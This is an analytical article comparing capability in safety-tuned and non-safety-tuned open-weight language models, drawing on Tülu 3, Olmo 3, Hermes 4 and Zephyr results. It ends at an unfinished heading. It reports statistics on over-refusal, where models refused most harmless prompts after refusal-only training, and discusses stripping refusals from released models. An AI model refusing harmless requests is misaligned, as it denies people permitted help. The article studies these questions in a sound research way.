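# Do open-weight language models without safety tuning differ in capability from their safety-tuned counterparts?

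## What is compared with what

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models. Developers usually train the version they offer for conversation to decline certain requests, and this training is called safety tuning. Other versions never had safety tuning, or had it but lost their refusals when someone altered the parameters after release. People disagree on whether safety tuning also reduces capability, meaning how well a model performs the tasks it attempts, partly because they compare different things. At least four kinds of model are called "the same model without safety tuning", and each differs from the safety-tuned version in more than safety.

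### From base model to chat model

Most developers publish a model's finished parameters but little about its training data. The Allen Institute publishes both, so readers can see where the safety examples are in the training data for two of its model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues built Tülu 3 on top of Meta's Llama 3.1 (*Tülu 3*, 2024), and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues trained Olmo 3 from scratch (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

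In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The developer then trains it for shorter stretches on selected material. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens weighted towards maths, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions in the same style.

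Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model was trained on, defines the three usual stages. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on prompts paired with good responses. Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt and shifts the model towards the better one. The common method, direct preference optimization, trains the model directly on these comparisons, whereas the older reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate model to score responses. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model is rewarded for correctly completing tasks that a program can check. A reasoning model such as Olmo 3 Think goes through the same stages with examples that contain a long chain of reasoning before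 the answer.

In both families, the labelled safety examples appear in the first two stages of post-training, mixed with the other training data. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

| Model and stage | Safety prompts | All prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Tülu 3, preference training (whole pool) | 63,695 | 425,145 | 15.0% |
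| Olmo 3 Think 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, preference training | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |

Tülu's reinforcement learning stage covers maths and precise instruction following, and Olmo 3 Think's adds code and general chat. Safety is not a listed domain in either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 Instruct, the non-reasoning version, also has a safety category in both earlier stages, fine-tuning and preference training. The paper reuses the Instruct recipe of 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

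Besides harmful requests, Tülu's safety data cover requests that are incomplete or that no model could answer, and harmless requests that look harmful. This last group is included to prevent over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that when five chat models were trained on refusals alone, three were refusing over 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two within thirty. With helpful examples added to the training data, the selected versions refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14.0–22.6% of harmless ones.

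Models seem to learn most of their refusing behaviour during supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the released stages of Olmo 3 7B on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. Another model judged 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe, compared with 3.0% after the Instruct version's supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end of its training. Tülu 3 8B also became slightly less safe after supervised fine-tuning. Its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 after preference training and to 85.5 by the end, while its average over all benchmarks rose from 60.6 to 65.1.

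Developers can also take safety measures before safety tuning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight reasoning models. The company filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of their pretraining text, then trained them to refuse harmful requests. Only the refusal training counts as safety tuning, which by definition comes after pretraining. It aims to stop a model from sharing hazardous knowledge, whereas filtering aims to keep the model from learning it.

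### The counterparts

The base model is the easiest counterpart to find, provided the developer has released it (Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba has not released the one for Qwen 3 32B). It is also the loosest match, because the chat model has gone through all of post-training. For Olmo 3, that includes about two million examples of maths, code and conversation in addition to the safety examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety tuning. Modern base models have also already been trained on some data of this kind. Olmo's developers, for example, deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the last parts of base training.

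Models trained without safety examples can still differ widely in how willing they are to give unsafe answers. The institute also released Olmo models that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on maths, code, instruction following or a general mix. None of these training domains included safety, yet Latif and colleagues found unsafe-answer rates ranging from 10.3% (instruction following) to 55.7% (general). They caution that the models differ in data and objectives, but those differences are the ones of interest here.

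An independent fine-tune starts from the same base model, but another team does the post-training and leaves refusal examples out. Both models can then hold a conversation, which removes the most obvious mismatch, but they still differ in data, the models that wrote the example responses, training methods and computing budget. Such choices can change scores considerably. Lambert and colleagues compared their new fine-tuning data with their previous mix on 8-billion-parameter base models of the Llama 3 generation. With the new data, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 14.0 to 31.5, and the score on a test of precise instruction following rose from 42.3 to 72.8. Differences like these could hide a safety effect of several points in either direction. The starting model also needs checking, because some fine-tunes don't start from a base model. Hermes 3 70B started from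 the Llama 3.1 base model, whereas Nvidia's Nemotron version started from Meta's finished chat model, which Meta had already trained to refuse.

A matched pair comes much closer to what the question asks for: two models trained identically except that one had safety examples and the other did not. The developer repeats the training run with the safety datasets left out. Lambert and colleagues did this for the supervised fine-tuning stage of Tülu 3. Some differences remain even so:

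- Unless other data fill the gap, the run without safety examples is shorter, by nearly 12% of the prompts in Tülu's case.
- Chance plays a part. Tülu runs that differed only in their random seed averaged between 59.8 and 60.1 at 8 billion parameters, and between 70.0 and 72.6 at 70 billion, so one pair of large models could show a gap of two points that means nothing.
- Refusals hide in data that nobody labelled as safety data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) took the general part of Olmo 3's instruction dataset and removed the rows from a known safety set, and then also had to remove every remaining reply that opened with a refusal. Many example responses come from other companies' safety-tuned models, and a refusal by the teacher ends up in the training set unless somebody filters it out.

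Another comparison is between a released chat model and a copy that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses, which users call "uncensored" or "abliterated". The two versions share all of their original training, so they appear more closely matched than any of the other pairs, but the alteration can itself damage the model. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods of removing refusals differ in how much general helpfulness they preserve. Removing refusals from a finished model also differs from never training it to refuse. If safety tuning displaced some skill, removing the refusals may not restore it, so an unchanged score after removal does not prove that safety tuning left capability intact.

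The reverse design adds safety training to a finished model and tests the model before and after. Researchers use it mostly on reasoning models. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a clean example, comparing the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with RealSafe-R1-7B, which is the same model after training on about 15,000 safety examples. Roughly 10,000 of these are direct harmful requests, and 5,000 are attempts to trick the model into compliance. The study also makes a less clean comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained model that started from the instruct (chat) variant of Llama-3.1-8B. If the first model is the base model, as its name suggests, the two also differ by all of Meta's post-training.

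Even the clean version of the reverse design changes more than safety. The model gets extra training on responses that may not be in its own style, and gets it after its reasoning training instead of alongside it. The "before" model also usually has some safety behaviour already. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 54.0 on the safety tests that Ettinger and colleagues ran, against 31.6 for OpenThinker3, another reasoning model of the same size. The reverse design therefore measures how much capability a model loses when more safety training is added late.

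### The quantity wanted

All these designs aim at one number:

Δ = score with safety tuning − score without it, everything else equal.

A negative Δ means that safety tuning reduced capability. Any real comparison measures Δ plus the effect of whatever else differed between the models. That additional effect comes from nearly all of post-training when a base model is compared with a chat model, but may be little more than random seed variation for a matched pair.

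*SAVeR²* (2026), a proposal for safety training of reasoning models, formally defines the tax for the reverse design, which compares a model's reasoning scores before and after safety training. The tax is the size of any fall in the score, or zero if the score holds or rises. This definition attributes the whole change to safety training, which is correct only if equally long training on harmless material would have left the score unchanged. Checking that would require a third model trained that way.

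### Capability and compliance

A model can score lower on a test without being less capable if it refuses some of the questions. Compliance is how often a model attempts a request instead of refusing it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70% of the questions in a test but refuses a random 10% of all the questions. If refusals count as errors, it scores 63%, because it gets 70% of the remaining 90% right. Without the refusals, it would score 70%. Someone comparing the two versions could easily conclude from the seven-point difference that safety tuning had made the model less capable.

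Scoring only the attempted questions corrects for refusals if they are random, but they rarely are. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 of 100 questions and refuses ten. If the refusals are random, it should get about 63 of the remaining 90 right, or 70%. If it could have answered all ten refused questions, it gets 60 of 90 right, or 66.7%. If it would have got all ten wrong, it gets 70 of 90 right, or 77.8%. The model's score can therefore be three points too low or nearly eight points too high, depending on which questions it refuses. A careful comparison includes the refusal rate next to both scores. It also separates refusals from missing answers. Latif and colleagues report the share of prompts with a recorded answer as a separate figure, since a missing answer is not a successful refusal.

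Averages can also mix capability with safety by counting refusals as successes. Lambert and colleagues list nine benchmarks and a safety score for several very large models. On the nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V3 averages 79.0 and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct averages 78.1. With safety added as a tenth, the listed scores average 78.3 for DeepSeek (the table prints 75.9, which does not match its own rows) and 79.0 for Llama. Adding safety reverses the order even though neither model's capability has changed. Reading the "overall average" as capability would therefore make safety tuning appear to improve capability.

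### Alignment tax, safety tax, and who pays

The alignment tax is any loss of capability caused by training a model to follow instructions and human preferences. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) raised the possibility that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones before chat models became a mass product. The safety tax is the part of this loss that safety tuning causes, and researchers most often measure it on reasoning tasks. *Safety Tax* (2025) introduced the term to describe this loss in reasoning models that are safety-trained after their reasoning training.

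Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, use "alignment tax" and "safety tax" as synonyms, and define the safety tax as something that training on safety data "inevitably" causes. This definition assumes what experiments are supposed to test. Treating the terms as synonyms also loses a useful distinction. A chat model may well be worse than its base model at some task because of the thousands of conversations it trained on, with the safety examples contributing nothing, in which case it has an alignment tax but no safety tax.

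The comparison matters to users choosing which version to download. If safety tuning barely reduces capability, a model with its refusals removed complies with more requests but is no more capable, and may be less capable if the alteration damaged it. If safety tuning reduces capability a lot, even someone who only asks for help with spreadsheets gets worse results from the tuned model.

Developers face the choice earlier, during training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, warned that a technique with a high alignment tax, meaning a large loss of capability, might not be adopted. Developers who believe that safety examples lower maths scores by several points have a reason to leave them out. If they find that the loss comes from adding the examples last, or from adding only refusals, they have a reason to change the training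 method instead.

Refusals can hide a model's capability from people assessing the risk of releasing it. OpenAI notes in its model card that once a model's parameters are public, the company can neither add safeguards nor revoke access, and it argues that a rigorous assessment should include versions with modifications that a malicious party could make. In a virology test, the refusal rate may be far above 10%. If the 70% model refuses a random 80% of the questions, it scores 14%. A reader of that score would call the model harmless, but anyone who removed the refusals without damaging it would have a model that scores 70%.

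## Base models and independent fine-tunes against official chat models

The idea that alignment training reduces capability comes from research at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. Most of the open-weight models people now apply it to came later. Neither company released the models it studied for download, and the training covered much more than refusals.

### Where the alignment tax came from

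The earliest study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that modest alignment interventions did not hurt the performance of Anthropic's large models.

OpenAI's InstructGPT models went through heavier training and did score lower on several public benchmarks. After OpenAI trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, its scores fell on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage), and a set of French-to-English translations. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing the reinforcement learning updates with updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, and human raters liked the answers as much as before.

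The remedy's success suggests that much of the loss came from forgetting. If following instructions had directly competed with reading comprehension, restoring reading comprehension should have made the model worse at following instructions, but the raters noticed no decline.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that the effect depended on model size. Anthropic trained models of several sizes on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. The smaller models got worse on a wide variety of tests, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains only the question, and held level on few-shot tests, where it also contains some solved examples. The same training made models that Anthropic had first fine-tuned on code better at programming.

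The large models gained only on zero-shot tests, which suggests that training mostly taught them to recognise what they were being asked to do. A raw model may not recognise that it should answer a bare question, whereas solved examples make this obvious. Better knowledge or reasoning should have raised scores on tests with solved examples too.

The 2022 finding that models smaller than 13 billion parameters lose capability may not apply to today's models with 7 or 8 billion, because developers now train models of that size on trillions of tokens and use different post-training methods. The early results also can't separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of the training, because Anthropic rewarded harmless and helpful answers at the same time, and InstructGPT learned from general preferences between answers.

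### Base and chat scores

On ordinary benchmarks, open-weight chat models usually beat their base models. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models at 8 and 70 billion parameters with four tuned versions: Meta's Instruct model and three stages of Tülu 3. The tuned versions generally did better on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on standard tests.

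A chat model can score higher than its base model even if safety tuning reduced its capability, because gains from the rest of post-training can hide the loss. For example, if instruction training raises a maths score by ten points, preference training raises it by two, and safety tuning lowers it by three, the chat model still scores nine points higher than the base model.

Testers also have to prompt the two models differently. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, the published description of a chat model discussed below, lists leaderboard results with the number of solved examples included in each prompt: 25 for a set of science questions, ten for HellaSwag, five for the general-knowledge test MMLU, three for DROP and none for TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Most of these tests can be used on a base model because the examples show it the format.

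Other tests are designed for chat models. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, sent every question through a chat interface, and for DROP, a reading comprehension test, they asked for the answer between two tags. A base model might fail DROP in this format even if it reads just as well. If a base model is tested with solved examples and a chat model with instructions, the gap between their scores therefore reflects the difference in prompts as well as any difference between the models.

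For recent models, reasoning makes an even larger difference. Alibaba's official Qwen3 14B can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. In tests by Teknium and colleagues, it scored 28.5 on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, when it answered directly and 77.5 when it reasoned first. The measured gap between this chat model and its base would therefore differ by 49 points between the two modes, even though the safety tuning is the same.

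### What tuning narrows

Chat models do lose variety. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured for how many questions a model gives essentially the same answer every time it is asked. Liu uses "alignment tax" in a special sense, to mean the damage that uniform answers do to methods of estimating a model's uncertainty.

Liu took the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA and drew ten answers to each from Qwen3-14B-Instruct and from its base model. To compare two answers, Liu collected the pairs of adjacent characters that occur in each and calculated their Jaccard similarity:

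J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the two answers' sets of character pairs, so J is the number of pairs they share divided by the number that occur in either. Two answers with a similarity of at least 0.4 go into the same cluster. A chain of similar answers also forms one cluster, even if the similarity between the first and last is below 0.4. The single-cluster rate is the share of questions whose ten answers all fall in one cluster.

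The rate was 28.5% (57 questions) for the chat model and 1.0% (two questions) for the base model. The chat model's ten answers formed 3.58 clusters on average, and the base model's formed 9.26. Both models ran at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision can't account for the gap. Repeated refusals probably can't either, since TruthfulQA drew few refusals from the models Liu tested.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The main comparison limited answers to 40 tokens, or about 27 words. When Liu raised the limit on a subset of 50 questions, the chat model's rate fell from 32% at 40 tokens to 10% at 100 and 8% at 200, while the base model's stayed near zero. Longer texts have more room to differ in wording, which explains part of the fall.

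The paper also has internal inconsistencies. It states that five questions stayed uniform at all three lengths, but 8% of 50 is four. It also reports that the single-cluster rate rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5. Under the stated definition, a stricter threshold can only split clusters, so the rate should fall or stay the same. The work was done by one independent researcher and needs replication before anyone relies on the 28.5% figure.

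Other model families lost much less variety. The rate was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and 1.0% for Mistral 7B Instruct. Liu also followed two families through the stages of post-training:

| Stage | Zephyr: single-cluster rate | Zephyr: mean clusters | Tülu 3: single-cluster rate | Tülu 3: mean clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
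| Final model | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The comparison between Zephyr and Tülu 3 bears on safety tuning more directly than Liu's main result does. Zephyr's developers tried to remove safety behaviour from its training data, whereas Tülu 3 trained on more than 100,000 safety prompts. If safety examples were the main cause of uniform answers, Tülu 3 should have lost more variety than Zephyr, but it lost less. The two families differ in many other ways, and the 4.0% figure represents only eight questions. Still, the result suggests that the preference data and training method matter more than safety examples.

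Repeating the same answer is fine when the answer is correct. It is a problem when someone samples several answers to check whether the model is sure, because a model that always repeats itself looks just as confident when it is wrong. It is also a problem in tasks that need unpredictability, which West and Potts tested with random numbers, games and poems.

They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. All the tuned models favoured 7, and Meta's Instruct model chose it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their answers were spread much more evenly.

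When producing ten numbers at once from a set of eleven, the tuned models spread their choices more evenly than the base models, mainly by avoiding repeats. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeats, which a truly random process would produce about once in 650 attempts. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a truly random process would.

In the games, an opponent could see the probability the model gave to each move and played against the most likely one. In rock paper scissors, the opponent chose the move that beat the model's most likely move, and in hide and seek, it searched the most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

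| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, with preference training | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, complete | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
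| Meta's Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in all four columns, although it lost more rounds of rock paper scissors than it won. Liu attributes the collapse in variety mainly to preference training. In rock paper scissors, that stage did hurt Tülu's performance more than supervised fine-tuning did, but in hide and seek, supervised fine-tuning caused the larger drop at both sizes.

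West and Potts had people compare four-line poems by three 70-billion-parameter models: the base model, Meta's Instruct and the complete Tülu 3. Each contest covered one of four topics and one quality, with five poems from each model. The base model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four topics, but it never won for pleasantness and won only one of the four contests for overall preference. Its poems also had the lowest median rank for preference. Because there were so few contests and only the best poem counted in each, the results are suggestive evidence about originality and don't show that base models write better poetry.

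The method also slightly favours the base models. West and Potts discarded answers that didn't fit the requested format, and kept generating poems until they had 20 of the right length. That makes sense when studying randomness, but it leaves out failures to follow instructions, which are a base model's main weakness and which a user who wants a usable poem on the first attempt would notice.

All four tuned versions were trained on safety examples along with a great deal of other data. The experiments therefore show that common post-training recipes reduce unpredictability, but not that the safety examples contributed to the reduction.

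### Hermes 4 against the official Qwen3

Nous Research describes Hermes 4, its family of independent fine-tunes, as "neutrally-aligned". The 14-billion-parameter version and Alibaba's official chat model both start from the Qwen3 14B base model. Teknium and colleagues tested both models in the same set-up, with and without reasoning.

| Test | Hermes 4, reasoning | Qwen3, reasoning | Hermes 4, direct | Qwen3, direct |
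|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 55.4 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 28.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.5 | 61.2 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.2 | 62.0 | 39.0 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.1 | 84.7 | 79.2 | 81.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 5.5 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 74.8 | 91.6 | 78.8 | 92.1 |
| RefusalBench (higher mostly means fewer refusals) | 74.3 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 23.4 |

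RefusalBench has 166 prompts in 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse. Another model judges whether each answer is a refusal. Complying usually earns the point, but in three categories, including suicide and self-harm, refusing does, so the score is not a simple compliance rate. If the prompts were spread evenly over the categories, a model that refused nothing would score about 91, and one that refused everything would score about 9.

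Hermes 4 refuses less than the official model in both modes, but it still refuses a fair amount. Without reasoning, it scores 39.9, slightly below the official model with reasoning. Switching off reasoning lowers the Hermes score by 34 points, more than the 32-point gap between the two models when both reason. Treating Hermes 4 as the version without refusals and Qwen3 as the version with them would exaggerate the contrast. Some of Hermes 4's refusals may have come from its teacher models.

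The official model leads on 15 of the 17 tests other than RefusalBench with reasoning, and on 16 without it. These results don't support the view that leaving out refusals makes a model more capable. They don't show that refusals help either, because the gap varies so much with the type of task. With reasoning, the two models are almost level on general knowledge and short factual questions, but 22 points apart on AIME and 17 on precise instructions. The largest gaps are in skills that depend heavily on post-training, as one would expect if Alibaba's training simply taught maths and instruction following better.

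The Hermes recipe shows how much fine-tuning choices can affect benchmark scores. After the first round of fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned for so long on 60% of LiveCodeBench samples that it ran out of space before answering. In a second round, Teknium and colleagues trained it to stop reasoning at 30,000 tokens and give an answer. This raised its LiveCodeBench score from 28.6 to 42.5, while its score on the 2025 AIME slipped from 48.7 to 46.8.

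In the report's comparison at 70 billion parameters, the model that refuses less does better at maths, the reverse of the 14-billion-parameter result. Hermes 4 scores 73.5 on the 2024 AIME with reasoning, while Cogito, another open-weight model of that size, scores 32.2. Hermes 4 also refuses far less, scoring 59.5 on RefusalBench against Cogito's 15.3. The two pairs therefore don't show a consistent link between refusals and maths scores. Nor does the 70-billion-parameter pair show a general advantage for the model that refuses less, since Cogito is ahead on MMLU and SimpleQA.

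### Zephyr and its filtered data

Hugging Face makes a more direct claim about its Zephyr model, that safety behaviour in the training data lowers performance. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B for helpfulness, without considering safety, on conversations and preferences that other models had produced. In its description of the released model, Hugging Face reports that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the model's MT-Bench score and made it more helpful. It also warns that the model is likely to generate problematic text when asked to.

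The paper explains part of what the developers removed. The first dataset, UltraChat, contained 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained on all of them tended to begin its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. It also capitalized words incorrectly. Tunstall and colleagues corrected the capitalization and filtered out unwanted responses, which left about 200,000 conversations.

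The reported gain is plausible, but it may have little to do with capability. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to 160 conversational questions from 1 to 10. An irrelevant disclaimer makes an answer about cleaning a car worse, so GPT-4 could reasonably rate it lower even if the model could explain how to do it. Removing the disclaimers would then raise the rating without making the model more capable.

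The filtering also cut the dataset by more than four-fifths, and the corrected capitalization could have raised the judge's scores too. Hugging Face gives no score for a version trained on the unfiltered data, so readers can't tell how large the gain was or which change produced it.

In its published results, Zephyr outscores Mistral AI's own chat model, which starts from the same base, on MT-Bench (7.34 to 6.84) and MMLU (61.4 to 55.4). But Tunstall and colleagues gave Zephyr a preference-training stage based on 64,000 prompts, and they don't describe any safety tuning in Mistral AI's model. If that model had little or none, then neither model had much safety tuning, and Zephyr's lead comes from better training.

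A second comparison shows that chat ratings can differ widely from other measures of capability. Zephyr scores higher than the much larger Llama 2 Chat 70B on MT-Bench (7.34 against 6.86) but well below it on MMLU (61.4 against 69.8). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Zephyr solved only 12.7% with five examples in the prompt. People who preferred Zephyr's answers to those of a more cautious model may have been right about its manner, but their preference is weak evidence of its maths ability.

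To test the claim about built-in alignment, the developers would have needed to compare two matched versions, with the same number of conversations and corrected capitalization in both, on tests with checkable answers as well as MT-Bench.

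## The same training run with and without safety examples

Unlike Zephyr, Tülu 3 includes an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient, in this case the safety data. Lambert and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the final supervised fine-tuning mixture and another on the same mixture without the safety datasets, then gave both models the same tests. Removing the safety prompts shrinks the mixture from about 939,000 prompts to 828,000.

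### The Tülu 3 ablation

| Test | With safety data | Without safety data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 | +18.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.1 | 62.0 | +0.1 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 29.3 | 29.5 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 45.5 | +1.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 67.9 | 68.3 | −0.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 61.3 | 59.4 | +1.9 |
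| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 | 76.9 | −0.7 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 31.5 | 32.6 | −1.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.5 | +1.7 |
| HumanEval+ (the same, with more checks) | 81.4 | 79.6 | +1.8 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 | +1.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged chat answers) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Published average of all twelve rows | 60.1 | 58.0 | +2.1 |
| Average of the eleven capability tests | 57.1 | 56.5 | +0.6 |

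The published average combines twelve scores, one of which is for safety, and the safety score accounts for 1.5 of the 2.1 points between the models. The model trained with safety data is still 0.6 points ahead across the other eleven, so leaving that data out did not improve overall performance on them.

Lambert and colleagues also removed three other kinds of data, one at a time, which gives a rough idea of how much scores on these tests change with the mixture. WildChat consists of real users' conversations with GPT-4, and the persona data are synthetic maths, programming and instruction-following examples.

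| Data removed | Published average | Average of the eleven capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 57.1 |
| Safety | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 55.6 |
| Persona data | 58.6 | 55.3 |
| Maths | 58.2 | 55.0 |

Removing the safety data lowers the published average the most of the four removals, but lowers the capability average the least. WildChat is a useful comparison because its 100,000 prompts are close to the number of safety prompts. Removing it lowers the capability average by 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 for safety. Removing the maths data lowers GSM8K by 12.1 points and MATH by 8.0, so the loss of relevant training data can show up in the test scores.

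The lead of 0.6 points is probably not a benefit of safety examples as such. The full mixture's 60.1 is the best result from five random seeds, and the other four each scored 59.8 or 59.9. The run without safety data appears to be a single attempt, so the comparison favors the full mixture by about 0.2 points. The smaller mixture also gave the model less training data, and Lambert and colleagues found that average scores rose as they used more of their data. Still, the five seeds scored within 0.3 points of each other, so a loss of two or three points from safety data would have been easy to see.

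A smaller loss in one subject is harder to rule out. The two maths scores are 0.7 and 1.1 points higher without the safety data. The paper reports the seed results only as averages, so readers can't tell whether a one-point change on MATH is more than chance. If the safety examples did reduce this model's capability, the loss is most likely in maths and about one point.

Lambert and colleagues chose the mixture by looking at these same development tests, which could favour the full version. They therefore kept a second set of tests aside and did not look at the results while developing the models. On five of those tests, the model averages 29.9 with safety data and 29.7 without:

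- Graduate-level science is level at 31.9, and following unfamiliar kinds of precise instruction is level at 17.6.
- A collection of exam questions favours the safety data by 0.6 points, 56.2 to 55.6.
- A third maths test goes the other way, 32.3 to 32.6.
- Programming favours the safety data by 11.5 to 10.8. With only 148 tasks in that test, the whole difference is one task.

These scores should not be mixed with others from the same paper. The paper elsewhere lists the same fine-tuned model at 65.9 on MMLU instead of 62.1, a bigger gap than any capability difference in the ablation.

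### What the run without safety data still refuses

The Tülu model trained without the safety datasets scores 74.7 on the six safety tests. That is close to the scores of two chat models released for general use, Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (75.2) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct (75.0).

One of the six tests in the score, XSTest, has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, and the model earns credit for answering the harmless ones. But most of the other tests contain only harmful requests, and a model that answered everything would score close to zero on those, so the reduced model must be refusing many requests. It probably learned to refuse from refusals left in the remaining data, since models such as GPT-4o wrote many of the example responses.

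The ablation therefore compares a model that refuses fairly often with one that refuses very often. It shows that a further 111,000 safety examples barely reduced capability, but it doesn't measure how acquiring the initial tendency to refuse affected capability. A model with no such tendency might differ more.

The safety gain may be somewhat inflated. Two datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, supply 100,000 of the safety prompts, and two of the six safety tests come from the same research projects. Lambert and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with the tests, but they used unseen tests only for capability, not for safety. The model may have learned the style of the two related tests along with the general behaviour.

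The ablation also stops after supervised fine-tuning, so it would miss any capability loss from safety data that appears only in later stages. The released Tülu 3 went on to preference training and reinforcement learning, and its behaviour changed in both. Its score on a test of prompts that try to talk the model out of its refusals fell from 88.3 after fine-tuning to 62.0 at the end, while its score on XSTest rose from 90.4 to 93.3.

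### Three mixtures in six languages

Developers had reason to expect a larger loss of capability. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 and Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless training as evidence that making safety a goal of post-training affects general performance. The paper studies this trade-off in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic, starting from an early version of Cohere's Aya 23 8B.

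Paid native speakers wrote about 900 harmful prompts per language. The team took 100 of these in each language, had another model write variations on them, collected two answers to each prompt, and asked GPT-4 which answer was better. They built general-purpose data in a similar way from translated English conversations. They then defined three mixtures:

| Share of safety data | Total examples | Safety examples | General examples |
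|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| 15% | 35,457 | 5,457 | 30,000 |
| 100% | 5,457 | 5,457 | 0 |

The main results come from the 15% mixture. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers cut the rate of harmful outputs by 56.6% compared with the starting model. Following it with direct preference optimization gave a similar cut of 54.7%, and GPT-4 picked the resulting model's answers to general questions 71% of the time.

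So a model can become safer and more pleasing in the same training run. But this doesn't show whether the safety examples made the model worse at anything. The starting model had neither the safety data nor the 30,000 general examples, and the general examples could account for the whole improvement in chat quality. Comparing the 15% and 0% mixtures would not settle the question either, because the 0% mixture has twice as much general data. A matched design would have used the same 30,000 general examples with and without the 5,457 safety examples.

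This is also a weak measure of capability, for the same reason as Zephyr's MT-Bench scores. But the team also included a translation test, which has reference answers, and they describe the overall loss of general performance as minimal. They called the mixture containing only safety data unrealistic because they expected it to impair general performance.

### Swapping general examples for safety examples

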